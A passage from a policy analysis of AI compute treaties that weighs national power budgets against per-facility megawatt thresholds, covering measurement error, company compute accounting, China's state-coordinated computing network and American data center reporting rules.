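This figure is the average draw of all data centers, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. Epoch AI says only that AI computing draws "tens of gigawatts" worldwide, so no one can tell from the published figures how much of the total a budget for AI would cover.

Forecasts differ much more. Tanner and colleagues also cite an estimate that data centers could use almost 1,050 TWh in 2026, or 120 GW on average. That would be more than double consumption in 2025, and the IEA does not expect consumption to reach even 945 TWh until 2030.

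Even estimates of past consumption differ. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a report for the US Department of Energy, estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. Growth at a steady rate toward those projections would put consumption in 2024 between 199 and 223 TWh. But Tanner and colleagues also say that the United States accounted for 45% of the world total in 2024, which is 187 TWh. The difference equals an average of 1.4 to 4.2 GW. Growth may not have been steady, so the two sources may not conflict, but a treaty would have to resolve a difference of that size.

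The laboratory's range for 2028 corresponds to an average of 37 to 66 GW. A negotiator who agreed to a 50 GW cap on all American data centers could not tell from this forecast whether the cap would force deep cuts or none.

Better reporting rules would help. Tanner and colleagues say technology companies face few, if any, consistent requirements to disclose the energy used to train their models. Those that publish figures use different methods, and some leave out training altogether. Under its energy efficiency directive, the EU collects data on the total energy use of large data centers. That data is closer to what a budget would need, but analysts would still have to infer how much of the energy went to AI.

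### Company accounts and the 6% figure

Dean and Larsen, whose plan to control what companies use their computing for came up earlier, designed detailed accounts for individual companies. The accounts measure computing in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and involve four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job, the type and number of chips it used, when it ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data. For customers' requests, it includes the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on the results.
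2. **Sorting.** Accountants convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and estimate how much computing stood idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of computing in each category, its conversion rates, any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error.
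4. **Audit.** The auditor, an independent third party, verifies the disclosure.

The disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities. Projects that use more computing are more likely to be in the sample. If a company mislabeled a project that took up 10% of this computing, the chance that the project would appear at least once in 30 draws is

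1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

For a project that took up 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the label was wrong.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these accounts in documents where false statements are punishable, starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later in financial reports. They list several ways to cheat, including running jobs on computing outside the company and mislabeling capabilities research. They think stronger audits could achieve the 6% error mentioned earlier even against determined cheating. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

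The accounts show how companies divide their computing between purposes, so the 6% is not an estimate of how well anyone could measure a country's electricity use. Some of the possible errors would not affect a power budget. For example, if a company labels a research project as customer service, its reported share for research is wrong but its power draw is the same.

Converting chip-hours to electricity would also introduce errors. A million H100-equivalent hours take about 1,500 MWh on H100s but only about 1,100 MWh on GB200 chips. A company's logs record the type of chip, so its auditor could correct for this, but the owners of thousands of smaller sites may keep no such logs.

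The larger difference is that a government can hide computing from auditors more easily than a company can. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors must check both that the visible computing is used as the company claims and that none is hidden. At a company, they can compare the logs with purchase records and rental contracts, and employees risk prosecution if they lie. A government that cheated on a treaty could order its companies to falsify their records and could protect the people who did it.

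Hidden or poorly measured sites can cause a large share of the error in a national total. Suppose a country's AI data centers draw 50 GW. Inspectors measure 45 GW of that to within 6% and estimate the other 5 GW, at small or undeclared sites, to within 50%. The measurement could be off by 2.7 GW and the estimate by 2.5 GW. In the worst case, the total is off by 5.2 GW, or just over 10%, and nearly half of that error comes from sites that draw a tenth of the power.

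### What a 6% error would mean

Suppose, optimistically, that inspectors could measure a whole country's AI power use to within 6%, and that its budget was 50 GW. A budget that large is conceivable. Tanner and colleagues cite Anthropic's projection that the American AI industry would need 50 GW of new capacity by 2028, about twice the peak demand of New York City.

6% × 50 GW = 3 GW

That is about three times the capacity of the largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at 946 MW in September 2026. With GB200 hardware, 3 GW would run about 1.1 million chips. If a country linked them together, they could complete a training run about 30 times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, and their entire power draw would fall within the margin of error.

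The margin would also cause disputes. Inspectors could be sure that the country had complied only if they measured less than 47.2 GW, and that it had broken the agreement only if they measured more than 53.2 GW. Negotiators would have to decide in advance whether to treat a result in between as a violation. If a country had to stay below 47.2 GW to be safe, it would lose 2.8 GW of lawful computing because of the poor measurement. If inspectors accused nobody below 53.2 GW, the budget would in practice be higher than the number in the treaty.

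Errors at individual sites don't necessarily add up to this much. If the country had 500 sites of 100 MW, and the reading at each was off by 6% at random, readings that were too high would mostly offset those that were too low. The typical error in the total would be

6 MW × √500 ≈ 134 MW

which is less than 0.3% of the budget. The full 3 GW appears only when the errors go in the same direction, because the method misses private generators everywhere, for example, or because the country is deliberately understating its use. Inspectors should therefore worry more about power that the method leaves out than about the precision of the meters.

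A consistent bias also matters less under a limit on growth, such as the one Wenger proposed. If inspectors always missed 6% of the country's power, they would record a 5 GW increase as 4.7 GW. The 0.3 GW error would be a tenth of the error in the total. But a country could exploit this by changing what it hid from one year to the next.

The same percentage error is much less serious under a per-facility threshold. At a 100 MW site, 6% is 6 MW, or about 2,200 GB200 chips. A site that exceeded the limit by that much and trained alone could complete a run 6% larger. To gain a much bigger advantage at one site, an operator would have to exceed the limit by far more than the margin of error, and inspectors would probably notice.

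Under a cap on each data center, nobody learns how much power the country's AI industry uses in total. With a 100 MW cap, a country could go from 500 sites to 1,000, doubling its AI industry from 50 to 100 GW, without breaking the rule or giving inspectors a reason to add up the figures.

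## How the two rules fit China's state-coordinated computing network

China's government already adds up the country's AI computing capacity, although it counts operations per second rather than megawatts. At the end of June 2026 the total was 2.4 million petaflops, 51% more than six months earlier, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 achieves in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total equals about 2.4 million H100s. Nearly 90% of this capacity is in eight regions that the government chose for data centers.

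China plans where its data centers go and publishes their combined size, both of which seem to suit a national power budget. But many different organizations own those data centers, and the government controls them less tightly than one would expect from its plans.

### The plan to move computing west

In 2021, four central government bodies published a plan for national computing hubs. The resulting program, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. Companies build data centers in western provinces with plenty of land, wind and sunshine, and eastern customers use them over fiber-optic cables. In 2023, about 80% of China's data centers were still in or near the rich eastern cities, where land and electricity are expensive, according to Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). The program now has eight hubs and ten designated data center zones, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress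 in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026).

In December 2023 five authorities, including the National Data Administration, published another plan, to join the hubs into a national computing network (Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023). They wanted the hubs to provide most of the country's computing by 2025 and to get at least 80% of their power from green sources, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Science and Technology Daily that the aim was to make computing power as convenient to use as electricity.

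*算力互联互通行动计划*, a government action plan for connecting computing facilities, calls for common technical standards by the end of 2026, along with an identifier for each computing resource and national, regional and industry platforms that match customers with spare capacity. By 2028, it calls for standard links between nearly all "public" computing in the country. That term apparently means computing that owners offer to outside customers, so the plan may not cover clusters that companies keep for themselves.

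### Who owns the data centers

In a 2025 report, the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers. They cite a Chinese government-affiliated institute that counted more than 250 such centers built or announced by mid-2024.

Horinger, a data center zone in Inner Mongolia about 400 km from Beijing, is an example of the mix of state-owned and private companies. The telecom carrier China Mobile, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, all state-owned, have complexes there, as does Huawei, a private company, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). Local authorities count 62 data center projects at various stages and say that more than 80% of the zone's computing serves Beijing.

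Private companies are more prominent in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and the data center operator VNET have buildings there, and the city expects almost 90 data centers in total (Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode (2026).

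Local governments compete to attract these projects. Zhang and Xu (2026) report in a promotional article that Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidizes computing and the electricity it uses, and has set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund whose priorities include power and computing infrastructure. Cities that subsidize this electricity use would not welcome a cap on it.

### How much the center controls

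Science and Technology Daily reports that a national platform for monitoring and distributing computing is connected to about 70% of China's AI computing. The other 30% would be about 720,000 petaflops. But a connection doesn't mean that officials in Beijing decide what runs on the chips.

The Shanghai Data Bureau's call for partners, *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), invited owners of computing to apply to join the city's scheduling platforms. Owners who join must report the type and amount of computing they have and, in principle, stay for at least a year. The city therefore gets this data from volunteers, and the call does not list power draw among the items they must report.

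The amount of computing power that local platforms can direct is also fairly small. Chongqing, a city of about 32 million people, aims to have 100,000 petaflops available for scheduling by 2027, partly from data centers in Xinjiang (Chongqing Municipal Government, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, 2026). That is about 4% of the national total in June 2026.

Much of the existing capacity is fragmented or idle. Science and Technology Daily describes "computing silos" with scattered resources and incompatible standards. The technology company Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers used less than 30% of their AI chips' capacity on average, ABC Color reports. Yet Tencent couldn't buy enough chips itself, so its capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, less than planned (Yang, 2026, in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*). Chips can be both idle and scarce if the idle ones are of the wrong type or in the wrong place.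 The state research institute CAICT lists mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply to demand as constraints on the industry in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). The western provinces also lack technical staff, according to Caixin Global's *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers?* (2025).

Under either rule, if a treaty counts the rated power of installed equipment, a country that uses 30% of its chips could double its useful computing without raising the total power it declares.

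### Huawei's site at Horinger

The best public measurement of a large Chinese AI data center is Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye explain how they used satellite images to estimate the chips inside.

Cottier and Bye first identified the cooling units on and around each building. The type, size and number of these units indicate how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four of the campus's buildings had enough cooling for AI, with room for a combined 286 MW of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the north zone because they had few cooling towers. They then looked for signs of activity, such as water vapor above the towers and the colored streaks that moving fans leave in the images. Three of the four buildings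 seemed to be running.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were at Horinger, assuming that chips entered service four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is only about 7% of the computing at Colossus 2, though Cottier and Bye think just two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

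Epoch AI's online database entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the equipment in use at 170 MW. This is lower than 286 MW because one building isn't open yet and Epoch AI assumes that the zone's reported rate of 76% of racks occupied applies. The fourth building should raise the total to 216 MW in December, and a fifth to 351 MW in early 2028.

At 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the current equipment could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly smaller than Grok 4's. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would be half as large.

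Horinger also shows that equal limits in megawatts would allow very different amounts of computing. Its equipment uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 kW for the GB200 racks used in earlier calculations. A 100 MW Chinese site with this equipment would therefore have less than 40% of the computing of a 100 MW American site with the newest Nvidia hardware. Negotiators cannot assume that the gap will soon close, because Epoch AI expects the building planned for 2028 to add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 MW, which is even less computing per megawatt. China might still accept equal limits, but it would have good reason to ask for a higher one.

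### One facility or hundreds?

How a per-facility threshold applies to China's network depends almost entirely on what counts as a facility. The power figures in the table come from applying Horinger's ratio of 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent to official computing totals for larger areas. They exclude cooling and would be lower wherever data centers use more efficient chips.

| Sites that count as one | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment |
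|---|---|---|
| Huawei's largest working building at Horinger | 40,000 | 83 MW |
| Huawei's three working buildings | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| All AI computing in the Horinger zone | 146,000 | 310 MW |
| An average national hub | 270,000 | 570 MW |
| All AI computing in China | 2.4 million | 5,000 MW |

The whole network could be counted as one facility, because fast links connect its parts and a common platform helps allocate their work. Its power draw of about 5 GW before cooling would then be 50 times a 100 MW threshold, and every data center in it would be in breach. Negotiators could raise the threshold to 5 GW, but that would amount to a national power budget. Beijing would also object that most of the sites are unrelated. For instance, one runs a bank's software, while another serves DeepSeek's users.

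Now suppose that each data center is separate. If the 2.4 million H100-equivalents were spread evenly over 250 centers, each center would need about 20 MW. Even some of the clusters that China's government counts as large would be well below the 100 MW threshold. It reported 42 clusters of 10,000 chips at the end of 2025 (Gao, 2026, in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*), and 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips need about 16 MW. The ban would apply to a few sites like Horinger and would not affect most of China's AI computing.

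It would affect future campuses more. The energy company Envision has built the first 120 MW of a campus in Ulanqab and plans to reach 800 MW by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) puts the eventual total at 2 GW. According to TechNode, DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips to serve users, so a ban aimed at large training runs would also restrict a site not meant for training.

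Even the entries in the middle of the table are open to dispute. Each of Huawei's three working buildings uses less than 100 MW for computing. Cooling and other overheads would bring the largest to just under 100 MW if they added 20%, and to more than 100 MW if they added 35%. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network links them. A treaty with that definition would count Huawei's campus as one data center and China Mobile's campus next door as another.

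The difference between the two readings matters more if the network can train one model across several sites. Its main purpose is to send each job to a suitable site. But Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing, told China Securities Journal that a developer of large models could buy capacity from two suppliers and use both together over a fast private network. He thinks customers, rather than suppliers, should coordinate this. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, repeats a claim that an experimental network linking 40 Chinese cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. No independent test supports that figure, and mixed hardware would make such efficiency hard to reach across the ordinary network. Still, the government is paying for standards and links that would make training across sites easier.

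The network is usually best counted as hundreds of separate facilities, but facilities should count as one when a customer trains a single model across them. A rule that combines facilities when they share a training run fits this approach best, and China's platforms might hold some of the job records needed to apply it. A rule based on ownership would work badly because the central government ultimately controls the three big telecom carriers and the largest banks. American negotiators could argue that all of these companies' data centers have one owner, while Beijing could reply that the carriers compete for customers.

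### Could Beijing keep a national budget?

Since 2006, China's five-year plans have set a national target for *energy intensity*, the energy used per unit of economic output, and the central government has divided the task among the provinces. The plan for 2016 to 2020 added a ceiling on total energy use of 5 billion tonnes of standard coal (an energy unit, with one tonne equal to about 8,100 kWh). Chinese officials call the two limits "dual control".

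Only the ceiling resembles a power budget. The plan for 2021 to 2025 required energy intensity to fall by 13.5%. If the economy grew by 5% a year, a province could meet that target and still use 10% more energy at the end:

1.05⁵ × (1 − 0.135) ≈ 1.10

The provinces report their energy use, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, grades them. The NDRC can also restrict approvals for new energy-intensive projects in provinces that fall behind. Companies need an energy review before they build, and rules that took effect in 2023 exempt only projects that use less than 5 million kWh of electricity (an average of 0.57 MW) and less than 1,000 tonnes of standard coal a year. China's permit system therefore already covers data centers far smaller than a 100 MW threshold would.

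Provinces have still often missed their limits. In August 2021 the NDRC gave nine provinces its most serious warning because their energy intensity had risen in the first half of the year. Some cut power to factories in September to get back on target, while a coal shortage caused blackouts elsewhere. Inner Mongolia, which includes Horinger and Ulanqab, had failed its assessment for 2019. Beijing can force a province to comply, but it tends to act late and cause considerable disruption.

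Beijing could limit data centers more precisely through the grid. State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, both owned by the central government, supply nearly the whole country, and a regional state company supplies western Inner Mongolia, including Horinger and Ulanqab. If Beijing ordered these three companies to limit deliveries to a list of data centers, few large sites could escape. Envision's campus could partly escape because its own wind farms should provide over 60% of the 240 MW that its first two phases need. If that power bypassed the grid company's meters, the meters would record less than 100 MW, and both a threshold and a budget based on utility data would miss most of the site's consumption.

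China's energy policy is also moving away from the kind of limit a budget needs. Since 2022 the government has excluded additional renewable energy from its cap on total energy use, and in 2024 it announced a switch from limiting energy to limiting carbon emissions. A local official told the Spanish news agency EFE, in a report carried by ABC Color, that more than 85% of the electricity for Horinger's data centers comes from green sources. Under a carbon limit, a 100 MW site with that supply would count as less than 15 MW, and it could grow almost freely as long as it bought wind power.

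Beijing wants such sites to grow. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) argues that the latest national energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for wind and solar power that China would otherwise struggle to use. A cap in megawatts would remove that source of demand. The central government could probably keep to a budget if it decided that this mattered more, but it would be reversing its own policy and that of dozens of local governments.

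### What happened to cryptocurrency mining

China's 2021 crackdown on Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to process transactions and earn new coins, is the closest it has come to banning a type of computing. The central government called for the crackdown in May, provinces closed mines within weeks, and in September the NDRC listed mining among the industries to eliminate.

The figures below are estimates of China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining. Those up to 2022 come from researchers at the University of Cambridge. The last comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, and Reuters reported it in November 2025. The two sources used different methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

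| Date | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021, just before the crackdown | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining probably never fell to zero, because an industry is unlikely to vanish and regain a fifth of the world market within a month. But the crackdown was real. The combined speed of all Bitcoin miners, which anyone can estimate from public data, fell by about half between May and July 2021. Beijing closed most of the large mines in two months but had still not closed the rest four years later.

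The Cambridge researchers estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin mining used 138 TWh a year worldwide, an average of nearly 16 GW. If Chinese miners were about as efficient as others, their remaining 14% share used 2.2 GW, or 44% of the power listed in the table above for all of China's AI equipment.

AI computing should be harder to scatter than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines can run alone, need only a slow internet connection and have no other use, whereas AI chips are scarce and most valuable in large groups. The government may also have stopped trying very hard to find miners once the big mines had gone. Still, if Beijing could not or would not find 2 GW of banned computing that earned it nothing, its assurance to a foreign government that no undeclared AI sites existed would be weak evidence, even if sincere.

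### Could another government check it?

China's energy statistics have a mixed record. In 2012, researchers found that the provinces' energy data for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than the national data, a gap roughly as large as Japan's emissions. In 2015, after an economic census, the National Bureau of Statistics raised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years by as much as 17%. Inner Mongolia admitted in 2018 that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Overstating output makes energy intensity look lower, which can hide a missed energy target.

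Beijing also checks the provinces' data. In May 2026, the statistics bureau's inspection teams in Xinjiang invited the public to report false data, according to China Information News (2026).

Electricity data is probably better than coal data, because three companies meter nearly all the electricity and bill customers for it. But AI is too small to stand out in the national energy accounts. Equipment drawing 5 GW uses 44 TWh in a year, about 0.1% of the old 5 billion tonne ceiling. Even figures for data centers alone are vague. Science and Technology Daily reports that China's computing centers used nearly as much electricity in 2025 as two Three Gorges dams generate. The dam's annual output has ranged from about 80 to 110 TWh in recent years, so the centers' average draw could be anywhere from 18 to 25 GW.

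The official totals for AI computing are hard to confirm as well. The government announced 780,000 petaflops in August 2025 (China Daily, 2025) and 2.4 million for the following June. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, or about 690,000 H100-equivalents. These chips explain less than half of the increase. Other chips or a broader definition of what counts could account for the rest. A rough calculation from ChinaTalk's estimates of rented computing suggests that China has at least 4.8 million H100-equivalents at home, twice the official figure, so a treaty based on Beijing's own total would start with a disagreement over how much computing China has.

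Satellites can provide a separate check, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using them alongside other methods to monitor future AI agreements. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its 286 MW figure for Horinger with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The three figures agree fairly well, but Epoch AI's researchers told TechSpot that estimates from cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

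An error that size would make a budget unworkable. If analysts misjudged fan speeds at every site in the same way, a true total of 5 GW could appear to be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 GW. Foreign inspectors would need hourly readings from the three grid companies and from generators at the sites to make a much more accurate estimate, and they would need access to the hubs to confirm which buildings contain AI chips. China's government could provide all of this, but it has never given a rival comparable access to its power system.

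The same satellite images are already good enough to check a threshold in some cases. Even if Huawei's four buildings could support only half of the 286 MW that Cottier and Bye estimate, the campus would have room for 143 MW of computing equipment. An American analyst could still tell, without asking anyone in China, that it was built to exceed 100 MW.

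## How the two rules fit America's private data centers

China's government publishes a total for the country's AI computing. The US government has no such figure and is only starting to measure how much electricity data centers use. American companies choose where to build and how large each site will be, and they need land, local permits and a source of power.

A cap on each data center suits America's private data centers better than a national cap. The largest American sites are easy to find, and several laws and bills already sort electricity users by size. A national cap would require a nationwide record of data centers' power use, which nobody keeps, and a way to divide the allowance among competing companies.

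### Companies, landlords and grids

OpenAI's planned campus in southern Ohio shows how many parties can have a stake in one site. OpenAI will be the tenant. The developer, SB Energy, will build partly on private land and partly on land that the US Department of Energy (DOE) controls, where a uranium enrichment plant once stood. The first 800 MW, due in 2028, will mainly use equipment that the utility American Electric Power already has in the area, and later stages will need new gas plants.

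OpenAI also gets computing from other companies. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) lists Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as data center partners and says Microsoft will keep providing cloud services. If each partner declared only its own sites, no single declaration would show how much power OpenAI uses.

The table lists four of the largest American projects. The figures for Texas and New Mexico come from *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, a blog post by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group.

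| Site | Companies | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 MW | operating |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe (builder), Oracle (chips), OpenAI (user) | 1,200 MW at full size | partly operating |
| Southern Ohio | SB Energy (developer), OpenAI (tenant) | 800 MW at first | due in 2028 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | BorderPlex (developer) | 2,880 MW of generators | proposed |

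The record power of the computing equipment at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest site will pass 1 GW around the end of 2026 and 2 GW in the second half of 2027.

Many developers are building their own power plants because the grid can't supply them soon enough. The research firm Cleanview counted at least 46 data centers with on-site generation and a combined capacity of 56 GW, according to the Institute for Energy Research. Most of this capacity must still be planned or under construction, because all the data centers in the world drew only about 55 GW on average in 2025. In Texas, nearly half of the power plants under construction will supply data centers without connecting to a regional grid. Meta has arranged for 813 small generators at its site in El Paso.

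The US grid has many operators. The largest, PJM Interconnection, covers 13 states and Washington, DC. FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees PJM and five other regional operators. Most of Texas has a separate grid, ERCOT, and in much of the South and West individual utilities run their own. China's government could enforce a cap through three state-owned grid companies, but the US government would have to work through many private, municipal and cooperative utilities, and some of the biggest data centers would not be customers of any of these utilities.

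### American rules that already use a size limit

The US Senate's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Whitehouse and Fetterman, has one of the lowest thresholds. It would apply to any data center or cryptocurrency mine with more than 100 kW of installed computing equipment, which is less than one of Nvidia's GB200 racks. Each owner would report the site's annual electricity use and how much of it came from generators behind the site's own meter. The utility would separately report how much it delivered. The government could then check the reports against each other:

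total use − on-site generation used = electricity from the grid

The owner of a site that drew 1,000 MW all year, 900 MW of it from its own turbines, would report 8.76 TWh in total and 7.88 TWh from on-site generation. The utility should then report 0.88 TWh. If it reported more, the owner would have to explain the difference. If the owner understated the turbines' output and the total by the same amount, the reports would still agree, so inspectors would also need meters on the turbines.

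The bill would keep each site's electricity use confidential but make public each company's total across the sites it owns. A foreign government could use the published totals to check whether each owner stayed within a limit, but not whether each site stayed below a threshold. The electricity OpenAI uses at rented sites would appear under its landlords' names.

The bill would also charge fees for emissions above a regional baseline that would fall to zero by 2035. Like China's carbon limits, these fees would let a site with clean power grow almost freely.

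Federal rules for connecting large users to the grid start at a higher power level. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told FERC to consider national rules for large loads, generally those above 20 MW. He wanted faster connections, and asked whether grid studies could be finished within 60 days for users that agreed to cut their demand when necessary. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional operators to justify their existing rules or change them, because it thought a single national rule would be inefficient. The orders don't cover ERCOT or utilities outside the six regions (Linklaters, 2026).

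In Texas, the law SB 6 makes electricity users of 75 MW or more pay transmission fees and upfront development costs, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to restrict data center construction. In June 2026 the state's utility commission also approved a system for studying eligible connection requests of at least 75 MW in batches.

Other thresholds apply to reporting. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a proposal that would require monthly reports to a state energy commission but exempt sites with less than 500 kW of computing equipment. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), PJM's new Large Load Registry requires utilities to report customers that use at least 50 MW, and the body responsible for grid reliability standards has proposed rules for data centers of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines.

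| Size | Rule | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW of computing equipment | Clean Cloud Act | Senate bill | annual reports, emissions fees |
| 500 kW of computing equipment | state reporting proposal | bill | monthly reports |
| 1 MW | Energy Information Administration survey | proposed in November 2026 | annual reports |
| 20 MW | Energy Secretary's request to FERC | regional orders instead | rules for grid connection |
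| 20 MW | Senator Sanders's moratorium, first test | Senate bill | no new construction |
| 50 MW | PJM registry | in force since October 2026 | utility reports the customer |
| 75 MW | Texas SB 6 | law | fees and upfront costs |

Only the Sanders bill would ban anything, and it applies only to new construction. American law already has thresholds for individual sites, so Congress could build on rules like these if crossing a treaty's 100 MW threshold triggered only a report. A ban on crossing it would be new to American law and would need new legislation.

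### Whose sites a threshold would restrict first

A ban on sites above 1 GW would not have affected any site operating in September 2026, because even Colossus 2 drew slightly less. It would soon have stopped SpaceX from expanding that site and OpenAI's partners from completing the one in Abilene.

A ban above 100 MW would require much larger changes. SpaceX would have to spread Colossus 2 over ten sites, while a cloud company with twenty data centers of 80 MW could leave them all as they were. The threshold would therefore help companies with many medium-sized sites at the expense of those with computing concentrated on a few campuses. Companies would probably lobby over T accordingly, and some might support a low T.

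A threshold based on what a site buys from the grid would fail in the United States. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new services to users beside a power plant. Morton (2026), in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, quotes an example in which a user that needs 1,000 MW gets 900 MW from the adjacent plant and buys only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. This site would comply with a 100 MW limit that counted only grid service, even though it used ten times that much power.

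The AI Now Institute recommends that states review every data center able to use 20 MW or more, including those that make their own power.

Private power plants are hard to hide. Gas turbines usually need air pollution permits, and Epoch AI already combines permits with satellite images to track new sites. It is harder to find out who is behind a project. The AI Now Institute reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements. This secrecy would make it harder to enforce a rule that counts all of an owner's sites together. It matters less for a threshold applied to each site separately, because an analyst can estimate a building's power without knowing who uses it.

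Some campuses have several tenants. The federal survey described below would count buildings that share power and cooling networks as one campus. A treaty could use that definition and make the campus operator responsible for staying under the limit, though developers could avoid the definition by giving each building its own substation and cooling plant.

### Who could keep the national account

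The Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistics agency, would most likely keep the records. It has struggled to get information from data centers. A pilot survey it reported on in 2021 covered 50 data centers and received nine responses. In 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, but the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*.

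In March 2026 the agency started again with voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center, according to Rigzone's *EIA Launches Pilot Studies to Assess Data Center Energy Demand*. The questions covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. Because companies could report on as few as one site each, the pilots can test the questionnaire but can't produce a total.

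On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every data center with a design capacity of at least 1 MW. It expects about 1,400 filers and is taking comments until January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would begin in 2027 and replace estimates of power use with data from individual facilities.

This would be a large improvement, and the 1 MW minimum could serve as the reporting threshold for a budget. But its annual figures would not show the country's power draw in a particular hour, and they would include ordinary data centers.

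The survey might become less accurate if the government started using it to enforce a limit. A company has little reason to lie about its electricity use when the answer is used only for statistics. Under a budget, understating its use by 50 MW would let the company run about 18,000 more GB200 chips.

PJM's registry could provide a partial check because its data comes from utilities rather than data center operators. The registry would have to be extended to the rest of the country, and would still miss customers below 50 MW and most on-site power. Another U.S. Senate bill would have operators report to each state where they have data centers. A federal agency would then have to combine the reports and make sure the states had all measured the same thing.

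### Dividing a budget among companies

China's government could divide its electricity budget among provinces and state companies, as it has done with energy targets. The US government would have to tell private competitors how much power each could use, or create a market where they could buy the right to use it.

Three invented companies, A, B and C, show how the choice of method would matter. A uses 600 MW, B uses 400 MW, and C is new and wants 200 MW. Together they want 1,200 MW, but the national budget is 800 MW. For each megawatt, A earns $6 million a year after its other costs, B earns $10 million and C earns $12 million.

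The government could divide the budget in several ways.

- **Existing use.** The government gives A and B 80% of what they use now. C gets nothing.
- **Auction.** The companies bid for annual permits, and every winner pays the same price per megawatt. C and B outbid A and get all they want. A buys the remaining 200 MW, and its bid sets the price at $6 million.
- **Tradable permits.** The government gives out free permits according to existing use, then lets the companies trade them. A sells 200 MW to C and 80 MW to B, and we can assume that the price is again $6 million.

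The table shows each company's power and annual gain. The gain is what the company earns from the power, minus what it pays for permits, plus what it receives for permits it sells.

| Method | A | B | C | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing use, no trading | 480 MW, $2.88 billion | 320 MW, $3.2 billion | 0 MW, $0 | $0 |
| Auction | 200 MW, $0 | 400 MW, $1.6 billion | 200 MW, $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
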